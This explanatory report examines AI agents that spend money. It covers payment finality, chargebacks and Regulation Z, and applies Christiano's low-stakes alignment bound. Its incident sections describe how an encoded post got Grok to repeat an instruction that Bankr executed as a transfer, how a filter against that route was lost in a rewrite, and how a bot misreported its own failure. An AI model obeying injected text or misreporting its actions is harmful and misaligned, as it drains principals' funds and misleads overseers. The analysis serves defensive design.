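# Irreversible payments and the financial authority given to AI agents

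## What makes a decision low-stakes, and when a payment becomes final

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that plans and carries out a multi-step task for a person or organisation with little supervision. Some agents can spend money, and the person or organisation whose money an agent spends is called the principal. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes adoption as still limited. Its early examples include Amazon's "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other companies' websites for a customer, and pilots by Visa and Mastercard in which agents shop within predefined limits.

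An agent that can spend money will sometimes pay the wrong party, pay the wrong amount or buy the wrong thing. How much that matters depends partly on the payment rail, the system that moves the money, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain (the shared ledger on which cryptocurrency moves). Some rails give the payer a way to get the money back, but on others a payment is final within seconds. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025), an agent can itself choose between several US bank transfer systems by weighing objectives such as cost, speed, liquidity or fraud risk. The paper does not name reversibility as an objective. An agent told to pay as fast as possible could therefore choose a rail where mistakes are hard to reverse, even though nobody decided to take that risk.

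Whether all this is dangerous or merely annoying depends on when it is acceptable to let a system make mistakes and correct it afterwards. Alignment researchers have asked this question about AI systems in general.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. He proposed this as a simplified version of the alignment problem, not a description of the world, so that researchers could try to solve it first and treat catastrophes separately.

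The simplification removes the need to foresee every situation in which a system might fail. A system in use will encounter situations unlike those in its training, and it may behave badly in them. If one such failure could be disastrous, the developers have to think of the tricky situations in advance, which they can never do completely. If each failure does little harm and can be corrected, they can train the system on the decisions it actually encounters. It handles a new kind of decision badly for a while, then improves as those decisions are added to the training data. Suppose a shopping agent has never seen a hotel website that quotes prices in two currencies. It will book some rooms at the wrong price, but if the hotels return the money, its developers can use those bookings to improve it.

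Two conditions remain. Somebody must still be able to tell a good purchase from a bad one, since retraining on wrong judgements teaches the system the wrong behaviour. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources from people faster than they can respond.

Whether a decision is low-stakes depends on the environment, not the AI system. The same agent may be in a low-stakes setting when it holds a card with a small limit and in a high-stakes one when it can send wires from a company's main account. Refund rights and spending limits don't improve the agent, but they can reduce the harm its mistakes cause.

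### The bound, and what it means for money

Christiano also gives the idea a mathematical form. Let the system make T decisions in a row. For decision number t, let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the system chooses y now and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Three quantities matter:

- ρ (rho) is an upper limit on how far U[t] can differ between two possible choices. It bounds the harm that one bad decision can do, assuming good conduct afterwards.
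- k is the latency. The developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is to come within O(ρk√T) of the total utility that an aligned system would have achieved, where O(...) means "at most some constant times".

The square root comes from a bound on the total shortfall over T decisions. To measure that shortfall, we start with an imaginary history in which every decision is the aligned one, then swap in the system's actual decisions one at a time, beginning with the first. Each swap adds a shortfall of U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y\*[t] is the aligned choice and y[t] the actual one, and the total is the sum of these T differences. A system that never learned could lose ρ on every decision, or ρT altogether. But if the system learns by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training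 method, which adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples, the total provably grows only with √T when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single bottom). The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so going from 100 decisions to 10,000 cuts it tenfold.

The proof does not cover the models inside today's agents, because the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano offers only heuristic reasons to expect a similar result for them. He works the argument through for k = 1 and thinks that longer delays change little. The derivation also assumes that someone can compute U exactly, which nobody can. The bound is probably most useful for showing which quantities matter and when the approach fails. It offers little assurance if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is not small compared with everything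 at stake.

Christiano was not writing about payments. The translation into money that follows is not his, and it is looser than his mathematics.

A payment's contribution to ρ is the money the principal cannot recover, plus any other harm. If an agent books the wrong flight for $400, the airline refunds $340, and the principal misses a meeting, the payment contributes $60 plus the harm from missing the meeting. Since U is an expectation, an uncertain recovery counts in proportion to its probability. A 90% chance of recovering all of a $1,000 payment leaves an expected loss of $100, at least for a principal who can afford to lose $1,000. Since ρ is a maximum, the agent's typical purchase doesn't affect it. An agent that mostly buys coffee but is also authorized to send an irrecoverable $50,000 wire has a ρ of at least $50,000.

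k depends on how long it takes someone to notice the error and stop or retrain the agent. Christiano counts k in decisions, not hours, which makes a large difference for software. A person who buys two things a day and finds a mistake on the monthly statement has made about sixty purchases by then. An agent that pays for data a hundred times an hour makes 2,400 payments in a day.

Stopping the agent and retraining it both end the principal's losses, but only retraining changes the model. If the principal just takes away the agent's card, the agent provider (the company that runs the agent) may go on serving the same flawed model to everyone else. An easy refund can make this worse, because a principal who gets the money back may forget about the error and not report it to the provider. Recoverability lowers ρ but does not by itself lower k, and may raise it.

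### One payment from instruction to finality

Suppose a principal asks an agent to find decent headphones for under $100, and the agent chooses an $80 pair and enters the principal's card details at an online shop.

Payment systems ordinarily rely on an explicit order from the account holder for each payment. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that an agent's principal instead states a goal and some constraints, so there may be no human instruction for a particular transaction. They propose dividing agent payments into three layers, which form the intent, authorize the payment, and settle it. The AI model's unpredictable reasoning would stay in the intent layer, and fixed rules would decide what passes beyond it. They see the main risk as letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls or accountability. They offer the three-layer design as a principle and do not claim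 that existing systems all work this way.

The next step is authorization. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) describes it as MasterCard officials explained it to analysts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The shop's system sends the card details through the network to the issuer, the bank that gave the principal the card. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has $80 available. Fraud controls also run during authorization, but none of these checks tests whether the principal wanted the headphones. MasterCard reported an average network response time of 130 milliseconds.

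At this stage no money has moved. The issuer has only reserved $80 for the shop by placing a hold on it. The shop's system stores the approved transaction and later submits it in a batch, typically at least once a day, to the shop's bank, which card networks call the acquirer. In this step, called capture, the shop claims the reserved amount. Card payments with a PIN mostly skip the delay between authorization and capture, because outside Europe they combine authorization and clearing in one message.

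Clearing is an exchange of information. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines it as transmitting, reconciling and in some cases confirming transactions before settlement. For card payments, the network sorts the day's transactions by issuer and works out what each bank owes or should receive. Clearing can also create debts. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Unpacking clearing and settlement* explains that in a fast bank transfer, once the payee's bank accepts the payment order, the payer's bank owes it the money and the payee's bank owes the payee.

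Settlement pays off those debts. Card networks add up each bank's incoming and outgoing amounts and move only the difference. In the United States the lag is generally one or two days, according to *Innovations in payments* (2020), a primer from the Bank for International Settlements. The issuer then drops the hold and posts the $80 charge to the principal's account. Herbst-Murphy reports that most merchants have their money within 24 hours of submitting the transaction.

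It is less obvious when the payment becomes final. The CPMI defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, or the discharge of an obligation, and adds that it is "a legally defined moment". A provisional transfer, by contrast, is one that a party still has the right to revoke. In a real-time gross settlement system, which banks use for large transfers, each payment settles fully and finally when the bank sends it, as the Dallas Fed's *Discussion of 'An Efficient Liquidity Savings Mechanism'* explains. In systems that settle in batches, payments become final hours or a day later. The moment can be harder to determine with newer forms of money. A Chicago Fed article that considered stablecoins (cryptocurrency tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency) for payments to clearing houses listed settlement finality among the possible problems.

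A payment can also become final for customers before or after it becomes final between their banks. Some fast payment systems credit the payee immediately and let the banks settle later. Federal Reserve Financial Services notes that the payee's bank must then let its customer keep the money even if the other bank never pays. With cards, the customer can still dispute a purchase days after the banks have settled. Davidovic and Tourpe place card networks in a settlement layer that executes payments with irrevocable legal finality. That may be accurate for the transfer between banks, but it would mislead a shopper. For a principal whose agent has made a mistake, the useful definition of finality is the point after which the payment can no longer be reversed through the rail itself.

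### Push and pull

Much depends on who initiates the payment. The State Bank of Pakistan's *Payment Systems* classifies a credit transfer as a push payment because the payer initiates it and authorizes the debit. Wires and cryptocurrency transfers are also push payments. A direct debit is a pull payment because the payee initiates it with the payer's prior authorization. A card payment is also a pull payment, since the cardholder authorizes the merchant's bank to draw the funds. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Explanatory notes* to its payment statistics add that a direct debit may recur and that the payer may have given consent to the payee, the payee's bank or the payer's own bank.

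An agent can make different mistakes with push and pull payments. When it pushes money, it sets the amount and the destination, and a wrong account number can send the whole sum to a stranger. When it lets a payee pull money, it hands over credentials or a standing consent, and the losses may come later and repeatedly, as when a subscription service keeps charging after the customer has cancelled. But a system that lets payees withdraw money from other people's accounts needs a way to take it back from those who abuse that access, while push systems can work without one and often do.

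### Four ways of getting money back

The cheapest remedy is to cancel before capture, when the shop has only reserved the money and has nothing to return. If a reversal goes through, MasterCard's rules require the issuer to release the hold within a set period, and the principal loses only the use of $80 for a while. For an online purchase, the gap between authorization and capture may be most of a day, but a real-time gross transfer leaves practically no time to cancel.

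Once the shop has captured the money, it can give a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction. The original purchase stays on the record, and in the card system the return enters settlement as a debit to the merchant and a credit to the cardholder. A refund depends on the payee's goodwill or on a contract, so it works well for returning shoes in the wrong size but badly when someone has tricked the agent into paying, because the thief would have to issue it.

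An intermediary can sometimes force a reversal on an unwilling payee. With cards, this is called a chargeback, which the cardholder can demand only on certain grounds and within time limits. A chargeback is a new transfer that offsets the original payment. The network debits the amount from the acquirer's net settlement and credits it to the issuer's. This works because the acquirer is a regulated bank with future transactions to settle and a contract with the merchant. When payer and payee deal directly, there is no such institution to compel.

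The remaining possibility is that a third party, such as a bank, an insurer or the agent provider, compensates the principal from its own funds while the payee keeps the original sum. To the principal, this can look just like a reversal. If an airline fails before flying its passengers, they are entitled to refunds, and Herbst-Murphy notes that the acquirer must pay if the merchant cannot. The cardholder sees the same credit on the statement as after any other successful dispute, but the acquirer has taken the loss. If an agent provider promised to reimburse every customer for the same error by the same model, ρ would be small for each customer, but the provider would bear all the losses.

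### What a refund leaves in place

A refund can restore the payer's balance without undoing everything the payment caused. A principal whose rent money went to the wrong supplier may owe a late fee by the time the money comes back. After a full refund for the wrong flight, the right one may cost more than it did when the agent booked. Payees also act on payments. The shop has already shipped the headphones, so if the principal wins a chargeback and keeps them, the shop loses both the headphones and the $80.

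None of the four remedies addresses the non-monetary part of ρ, which may not be proportional to the price. For example, an agent might pay a storage company $15 to close an account and delete its contents. The company could refund the $15 the same afternoon, but the files would still be gone.

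## How AI agents come to make wrong payments

Agents make wrong payments for several reasons, and the reason affects whether anyone could have prevented the payment. An agent may get a number wrong because it misreads an amount or loses track of what it owns. It may misjudge what the principal wanted and pay a fair price for the wrong thing. A seller or a stranger may deceive it, sometimes by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. Or each payment may be sensible by itself while the total far exceeds what the goal was worth.

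One transfer can have more than one of these causes. In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on the social network X its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token. The stranger had told it a story to get some money, but most of the loss came from the agent's mistake about its own wallet.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The agent's creator, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program for operating personal AI agents. For weeks he let it read and write but not access money. Then he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in it, an account on X and access to trading protocols, and told it to be itself and have fun.

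Strangers soon created a memecoin (a token whose price depends almost entirely on attention) in the agent's name. They assigned the trading fees and 5% of the total supply to the agent's wallet. Meanwhile, the agent had begun answering people who begged for money on X. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to the person and post a mocking reply.

The mistake developed in five steps:

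1. The agent's session crashed. A tool call in the conversation had a name longer than 200 characters, which the model provider did not allow, so the provider rejected every request that contained the conversation.
2. Pash tried to compact the conversation, which means replacing the older messages with a summary. This failed too, because writing the summary also requires a successful call to the model.
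3. He started a new session. The agent's files survived, including notes on its personality and tools, but the new session began without the old conversation. The agent had learned about its 5% holding in that conversation and had never written it to a file.
4. Pash told the agent to read its old logs and catch up. From these it recovered the habit of buying tokens for beggars, but not the state of its wallet.
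5. A user asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the memecoin and checked its balance only afterwards. It found 52 million tokens, took them all for the new purchase and sent them.

OpenClaw had a safeguard against this kind of forgetting. Before it compacts a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important to disk. But the prompt runs only when the conversation approaches the model's length limit, so it didn't run after the crash. Pash was using an older version of the program, and he believes the developers have since fixed the bug that caused the crash.

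His account is one person's reconstruction, and it includes a guess about what the model took the balance to mean. Still, it explains much better than the early guesses why the whole balance left the wallet. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000, a thousandfold error. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) likewise mentions observers who suspected a decimal or interface error. But a slipped decimal point would empty the wallet only if the intended gift happened to be exactly a thousandth of the balance. The price doesn't fit well either, since $320 would have bought about 38,000 tokens at the price implied by Whale Alert's valuation. Someone probably worked backwards to 52,439 from the number sent.

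Two other explanations are also doubtful. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misread request for a small donation. If Pash is right, the agent read the request correctly but was wrong about what it owned. SolanaFloor reports that the agent itself claimed to have been trying to send $4 to the user, who had asked for about eighty times that.

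### Why the reported loss varies so much

Sikder and ForkLog put the value of the tokens at about $250,000, SolanaFloor and Whale Alert at roughly $441,000, and Pash at about $450,000. Each estimate is the number of tokens multiplied by a market price. The price of a new memecoin can change a lot within hours, and the reports probably used prices from different moments. ForkLog also quotes a post in which the agent joked about giving away a quarter of a million dollars, so the lower figure may have come from the agent itself.

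A seller could not have received any of these amounts. A quoted price comes from recent trades, which may be small. Anyone who sells a twentieth of all the tokens in existence quickly runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less and less for the rest. The recipient got only about $40,000, which Sikder attributes to limited liquidity. SolanaFloor reports that he sold everything within about fifteen minutes, which would mean he received about 9% of the higher valuation, but Whale Alert describes him as selling only part.

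It is therefore hard to say how much Pash lost. He could not have quickly sold the tokens for $450,000 either. He also writes that the token's total market value recovered within an hour, as people came to laugh at the mistake and traded the token. By his account, the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Few principals can count on their agent's errors attracting such trading. Sikder found no indication that anyone had reversed the transfer, and the blockchain offered no way to do so.

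The $50,000 that Pash put in may matter more for judging the stakes than any of these valuations, since he had apparently decided he could afford to risk that much. But anyone can send tokens to a cryptocurrency wallet, and this agent could spend whatever arrived. By sending it tokens, strangers raised the most it could lose in a single payment from $50,000 to several hundred thousand dollars at market prices. In terms of Christiano's bound, they raised ρ without altering the agent or asking its principal.

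### Grok, Bankr and the transfer of 4 May 2026

Bankr is an agent that trades or transfers cryptocurrency in response to plain-language instructions, including posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these accounts belongs to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions from the public on X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. So a chatbot that almost anyone could talk to had a wallet, and apparently no principal was watching it.

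People had already exploited this. In March 2025, according to Bankless, a user manipulated Grok into sending about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in trading fees that had built up in the wallet. The fees came from DRB, a token that Bankr had launched after Grok suggested the name. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies so that nobody could use one language model to pass commands to the other. Bankr's developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent.

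On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted an encoded message, which Grok decoded and repeated in a public reply. Bankr treated the reply as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) argues that Grok was doing what language models ordinarily do, and that the danger arose because another system treated its output as permission to spend. This seems right, since decoding a message for a stranger is harmless when the only result is a post.

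The wallet also held a membership token that expanded its transfer rights on Bankr. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave Grok this token, while CryptoSlate reports that he found it already in the wallet. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider expanded the agent's permissions, much as strangers had increased the amount Lobstar Wilde could lose.

Estimates of the amount again depend on the token's price. BeInCrypto gives $174,000 at the time of the transfer but $150,000 in its headline. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives about $200,000.

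0xDeployer announced that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the other 20%, worth about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation, with the holders of DRB. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force instead called the affair theft and claimed that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. According to the AI Incident Database, the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after receiving them, so the 80% may refer to value rather than to the original tokens.

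The attacker apparently gave this refund because people had found out who he was. A thief who had hidden his identity better might have kept everything.

The lost block is also a problem for the idea of correcting errors as they appear. Christiano's argument depends on a system continuing to behave better after it has learned from a mistake. Bankr's developers had found and fixed the weakness in their software, but a later version brought it back. They have since put a stricter block in place and pointed account owners to optional controls, such as a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies posted on X.

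### The fourteen wallets of 19 May 2026

Two weeks later Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse all losses. The amounts, the victims and possibly the method were different from those of the earlier transfer, though news reports often connect the two events.

The total loss is uncertain. The Merkle (2026) estimates at least $170,000, while Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* gives roughly $150,000. Bitcoinist (2026) calls the total unconfirmed and reports that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. It also reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker. Those addresses could also have held money from elsewhere, so the $440,000 is not an estimate of these victims' losses.

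It is unclear whether an AI agent made these payments. Xian described the attack as social engineering that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr, and most of the coverage repeated this. But in his post, which The Merkle reproduces, he credits the explanation to a reply from Bankr's own bot. The explanation therefore seems to rest largely on the bot's account of its own failure, and Lobstar Wilde's remark about the $4 is a reason to be careful with such accounts. The Merkle also describes encoded messages like those used on 4 May, but that detail may have been carried over from reports of that incident.

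Some of the evidence suggests stolen keys instead. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested to him that the attacker had obtained the private keys another way. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. A company would give this advice if it feared that the attacker held the keys, though it is sensible after almost any theft. An attacker with the keys could sign transfers himself without deceiving an agent.

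The victims had to rely on Bankr for compensation. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that Bankr's agent told a user that the balances were already at zero and that nobody can reverse a confirmed transaction. If Bankr keeps its promise to compensate the victims, the company will bear the loss instead of them. The Merkle reported that Bankr had not yet said when or how it would pay.

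### Valid purchases that the principal would not want

Reports of spectacular losses don't give an error rate, because they don't count the payments that went right. They also mostly cover large or funny mistakes, so an agent that overpays slightly every day is unlikely to make the news.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this more ordinary kind of failure. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves agua fresca and empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent doesn't know which restaurants can provide this or at what price, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget or preferences. The agents find out by writing to each other.

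Every agent connects to a central server, through which it can search for businesses, send and receive messages, propose an order, or pay. The experiments cover Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Because the customers and businesses are invented, the researchers know what each customer wants and what each business can supply, so they can compare the agent's choice with the best one available. In a real market, a principal who receives a decent meal may never learn that a better restaurant would have charged less.

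The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only under ideal search conditions. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model tested also had a "severe first-proposal bias", a tendency to accept the first offer to arrive. As a result, responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

The experiments date from October 2025 and cover models available by then. Models released since may compare offers more carefully, but confirming that would require a new test. The simulation also differs from real shopping, where a customer may already know the restaurant or may read reviews first. Bansal and colleagues list reviews, ratings and refunds among the features that researchers could add later. In the version they describe, an agent cannot request a refund, so the results show how agents choose what to buy, but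 not how well they repair a bad choice.

Even so, first-proposal bias is a problem for an argument that relies on low stakes. No single purchase does much harm, but a bias in nearly every purchase lowers the average outcome on which the argument depends. Retraining could correct the bias if someone noticed it, but the principal sees a reasonable price and a delivered order and has no reason to complain. If many customers used agents with this bias, sellers would also have reason to spend money on answering faster and less reason to improve what they sell.

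Whether a payment is wrong can depend on the agent's instructions. Whale Alert describes Lobstar Wilde as built to turn $50,000 in SOL into $1 million. If that was its task, even the $300 gift it intended to make was a mistake, and so were its earlier gifts. But Pash remembers telling it to have fun, and he was delighted by the gifts. A system with only the payment record could not determine which account is correct.

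The same problem affects agents that run up large costs while pursuing a legitimate goal. On the day of the accidental transfer, Lobstar Wilde hired strangers to do small tasks for $500 each. It paid one man to sit at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone and another to walk towards a mountain in Utah. It checked the work and disqualified three people for faking their submissions. Pash enjoyed this, but a company that had asked an agent to commission some photographs might object to similar spending. A hundred such tasks would cost $50,000, and every payment would go to someone who had done what the agent asked.

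Such costs can build up faster when an agent buys from other software. The agent in the earlier example, which buys data a hundred times an hour, would spend $1,200 in a day at 50 cents an item, even if the data did not contain the answer it was looking for. Its mistake would be to keep buying, with no fraud or misread number involved. The sellers would have little reason to give refunds because they delivered what they promised.

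### Which errors a spending rule could catch

A spending rule is a check that ordinary program code applies before a payment is sent. CryptoSlate recommends keeping this code outside the language model, a separation much like Davidovic and Tourpe's three layers. The code checks the recipient, token, amount and timing, and if any of them breaks the rules, it stops the payment or refers it to a person. An attacker who has fooled the model still has to get past the code. But the code usually has no information about why the agent is making the payment.

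Errors of amount are the easiest to catch, if the wrong amount is large. A limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift at any of the reported valuations, and so would a check that the agent was sending no more tokens than it had just bought. Pash mentions the simpler habit of checking the balance before and after a purchase. The $500 limit would still have allowed a smaller mistake. If the forgotten holding had been worth $150, the agent would have sent about $450.

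Spending rules could also have helped against the attack of 4 May. CryptoSlate lists approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation as controls that would have changed the outcome, although the amount saved by a limit would have depended on its size. Bankr's documentation already described a list of approved recipients, but somebody has to turn that option on. It is not obvious who would have done so for a wallet that Bankr had created automatically and nobody at xAI administered. Such a list would also have been useless for Lobstar Wilde, which often paid strangers.

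If the 19 May attacker held the private keys, checks inside Bankr's software would not have restricted him, because he could have signed transfers without using Bankr.

When costs build up gradually, the rule has to limit the total over a period. A limit of $500 per payment would have allowed all hundred of the imagined tasks, but a limit of $2,000 a day would have stopped them after the fourth each day. The daily limit would also have stopped a hundred useful purchases, so the principal has to know roughly what the goal should cost.

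The remaining errors look like valid purchases. When an agent accepts the first restaurant's offer or buys headphones the principal won't like, the amount is normal, the merchant is genuine and the payment is within budget. Someone has to judge the purchase itself to find the mistake. Deception can look just as normal if the deceiver asks for a small amount. Pash says the story about the uncle with tetanus was made up. If the agent had known what was in its wallet, it would have sent about $300 to a stranger who had probably lied to it, and a $500 limit would not have prevented the transfer.

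## How card chargebacks work when an agent made the purchase

A spending rule is unlikely to stop an agent from buying the wrong thing at a normal price from a genuine shop. If the shop refuses a refund, a principal who paid by card can still request a chargeback. But the usual reasons for a chargeback are that a thief used the card or that the shop failed to deliver. An agent's mistake often fits neither, since the principal gave the agent the card and the shop sent what the agent ordered.

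In the United States, Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, sets out what a credit card issuer owes its cardholder. The card networks' own rules determine when the issuer can pass the loss to the merchant's side. Debit cards fall under a different federal rule, Regulation E. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that shoppers have different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase with credit and debit cards.

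### From the claim to the merchant's answer

Suppose the $80 headphones from the earlier example never arrive, and the principal writes to the card issuer to dispute the charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the part of Regulation Z on disputed charges, requires this notice to reach the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge. The principal has to identify the account and explain the problem as far as possible, but doesn't have to contact the shop first.

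The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Until then, the principal does not have to pay the $80 or any interest on it, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. The issuer may give a provisional credit during this period, but Regulation Z does not require one. Once the period has ended, the issuer cannot take back a credit, even if new evidence shows that the cardholder was wrong.

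These limits can add up to about half a year. A charge from the first day of a monthly cycle appears on a statement 30 days later, the cardholder can wait another 60 days to complain, and the issuer can take 90 more. At a hundred payments an hour, the data-buying agent would make 432,000 payments in those 180 days. A principal who suspects an error therefore has to stop the agent long before the dispute is over.

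The issuer must reasonably investigate a claim before rejecting it. When a cardholder says a charge was unauthorized, the CFPB suggests that the issuer compare it with earlier purchases, check where the goods were sent, and ask what the cardholder knows about whoever used the card. These checks work well against a thief who has goods sent to an unfamiliar address. But an agent normally has goods sent to the principal's home, so a purchase it makes by mistake will look like an ordinary one.

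If the issuer accepts the claim, it credits the cardholder and can then send a chargeback through the network to the acquirer, the merchant's bank. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the acquirer and ultimately the merchant bear the loss from a charge disputed as unauthorized unless the merchant can show proper authorization. A merchant who contests the chargeback submits its evidence in a step called representment. According to Mekkaoui's *Chargebacks*, the issuer has by then already classed the transaction as fraudulent and refunded the customer, so the merchant is asking it to reverse that decision.

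The networks increasingly tell merchants what evidence will succeed. Mekkaoui, a payments consultant, describes a Visa rule, Compelling Evidence 3.0, that lets a merchant overturn a fraud claim by showing that earlier, undisputed purchases share identifiers with the disputed one, such as a device or internet address. Mastercard has an equivalent rule. Agents may make such evidence less reliable. An agent running on its provider's servers might share an internet address with thousands of other customers' agents, and it might not use any device the principal used for earlier purchases. If the banks still disagree after representment, the network can decide the case.

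Visa (2026) reports that it processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, or growth of about 5% a year. The increase may partly reflect people using cards more, but Visa doesn't give the number of card payments alongside these figures. It also doesn't give the share of disputes that cardholders won or the number that involved agents.

### Whether the agent had authority

The legal definition of unauthorized use is narrow and may not cover a purchase an agent made against its instructions. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the user must be a person other than the cardholder and have no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder must receive no benefit from the purchase. If the use qualifies, the cardholder generally owes at most $50, and nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details on the card.

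State law determines whether any of these kinds of authority exists:

- Express actual authority comes from an explicit instruction. In an example from Davis Wright Tremaine, the principal tells the agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each.
- Implied authority is the discretion an agent needs to carry out an instruction. An agent told to place the regular grocery order every Sunday has to settle some details itself.
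- Apparent authority exists when the principal's conduct gives someone else good reason to believe that the agent may act, whether or not the principal has allowed it.

Apparent authority is enough to remove the $50 limit. In a federal appeals case on FindLaw, both sides agreed that someone named Moore had neither actual nor implied authority to use a company's American Express card. The remaining question was whether Moore had apparent authority, because the company would then lose its protection for those charges. *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, a court opinion on Justia, likewise explains that the limit doesn't cover charges made with actual, implied or apparent authority.

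Under an official comment on Regulation Z, a cardholder who gives the card to a relative or coworker is liable for the charges even if that person exceeds the permission given. The case of a disobedient agent is very similar. If a principal tells an agent to spend no more than $100 on shoes and it spends $140, then by analogy the principal owes the whole $140. If a thief had spent the same amount, the principal would owe $50 or less. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that some banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use a card is equivalent to giving the card to a relative or friend.

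The analogy is not settled law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems, and *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, from the law firm Goodwin, claims only that the standard "arguably" covers an agent acting outside its actual authority. It probably wouldn't help a cardholder to object that the comment is about people and software is not a person, because the definition of unauthorized use also requires a person. If the agent is merely a tool, the purchase looks like the cardholder's own.

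The cardholder has a better argument if the agent was deceived. Regulation Z counts a transaction as unauthorized if someone initiated it through fraud. If an attacker used prompt injection to make an agent buy him gift cards, the cardholder could argue that the attacker initiated the purchase and that the cardholder got nothing from it. The issuer could reply that the agent initiated it, using a card the cardholder had willingly provided. The rule predates this kind of fraud, and it isn't obvious which side would win.

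A principal can end their liability for later charges by telling the issuer that the agent no longer has permission to use the card. A phone call is enough. Turning off the agent in its provider's app may stop the purchases, but it doesn't notify the issuer.

Some banks are also writing the relatives' rule into their contracts. Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes new Wells Fargo terms that treat the customer as having authorized every transaction an agent initiates, and similar Chase terms that take effect in January 2027. These terms concern agents that log in to bank accounts, so they don't directly settle a dispute over a card purchase in a shop, but they suggest what the banks would argue. Under Regulation Z, an issuer can't use a contract to raise a consumer's liability for unauthorized use, but a contract might still influence whether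 a court considers the use authorized. Companies have less protection, because an organisation with at least ten employee cards from one issuer can agree to give up the $50 limit.

### Wrong shoes and missing shoes

In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Wagner and Mushahwar imagine a consumer who asks an AI assistant to find the best deal on running shoes. The assistant buys a pair the consumer would never have chosen. If the consumer disputes the purchase as unauthorized, the card issuer can point out that the assistant had permission to buy running shoes.

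The consumer would be in a much stronger position if the shoes had never arrived. Regulation Z treats a charge for undelivered goods as a billing error whether or not the purchase was authorized, so the consumer can admit that the agent had full authority and still win. This protects principals against fake online stores that never deliver, a fraud that agents seem prone to. Payment executives told Mint that they were seeing more fraud with agents, including purchases from such stores, though agent purchases are still few and the article gives no fraud rate.

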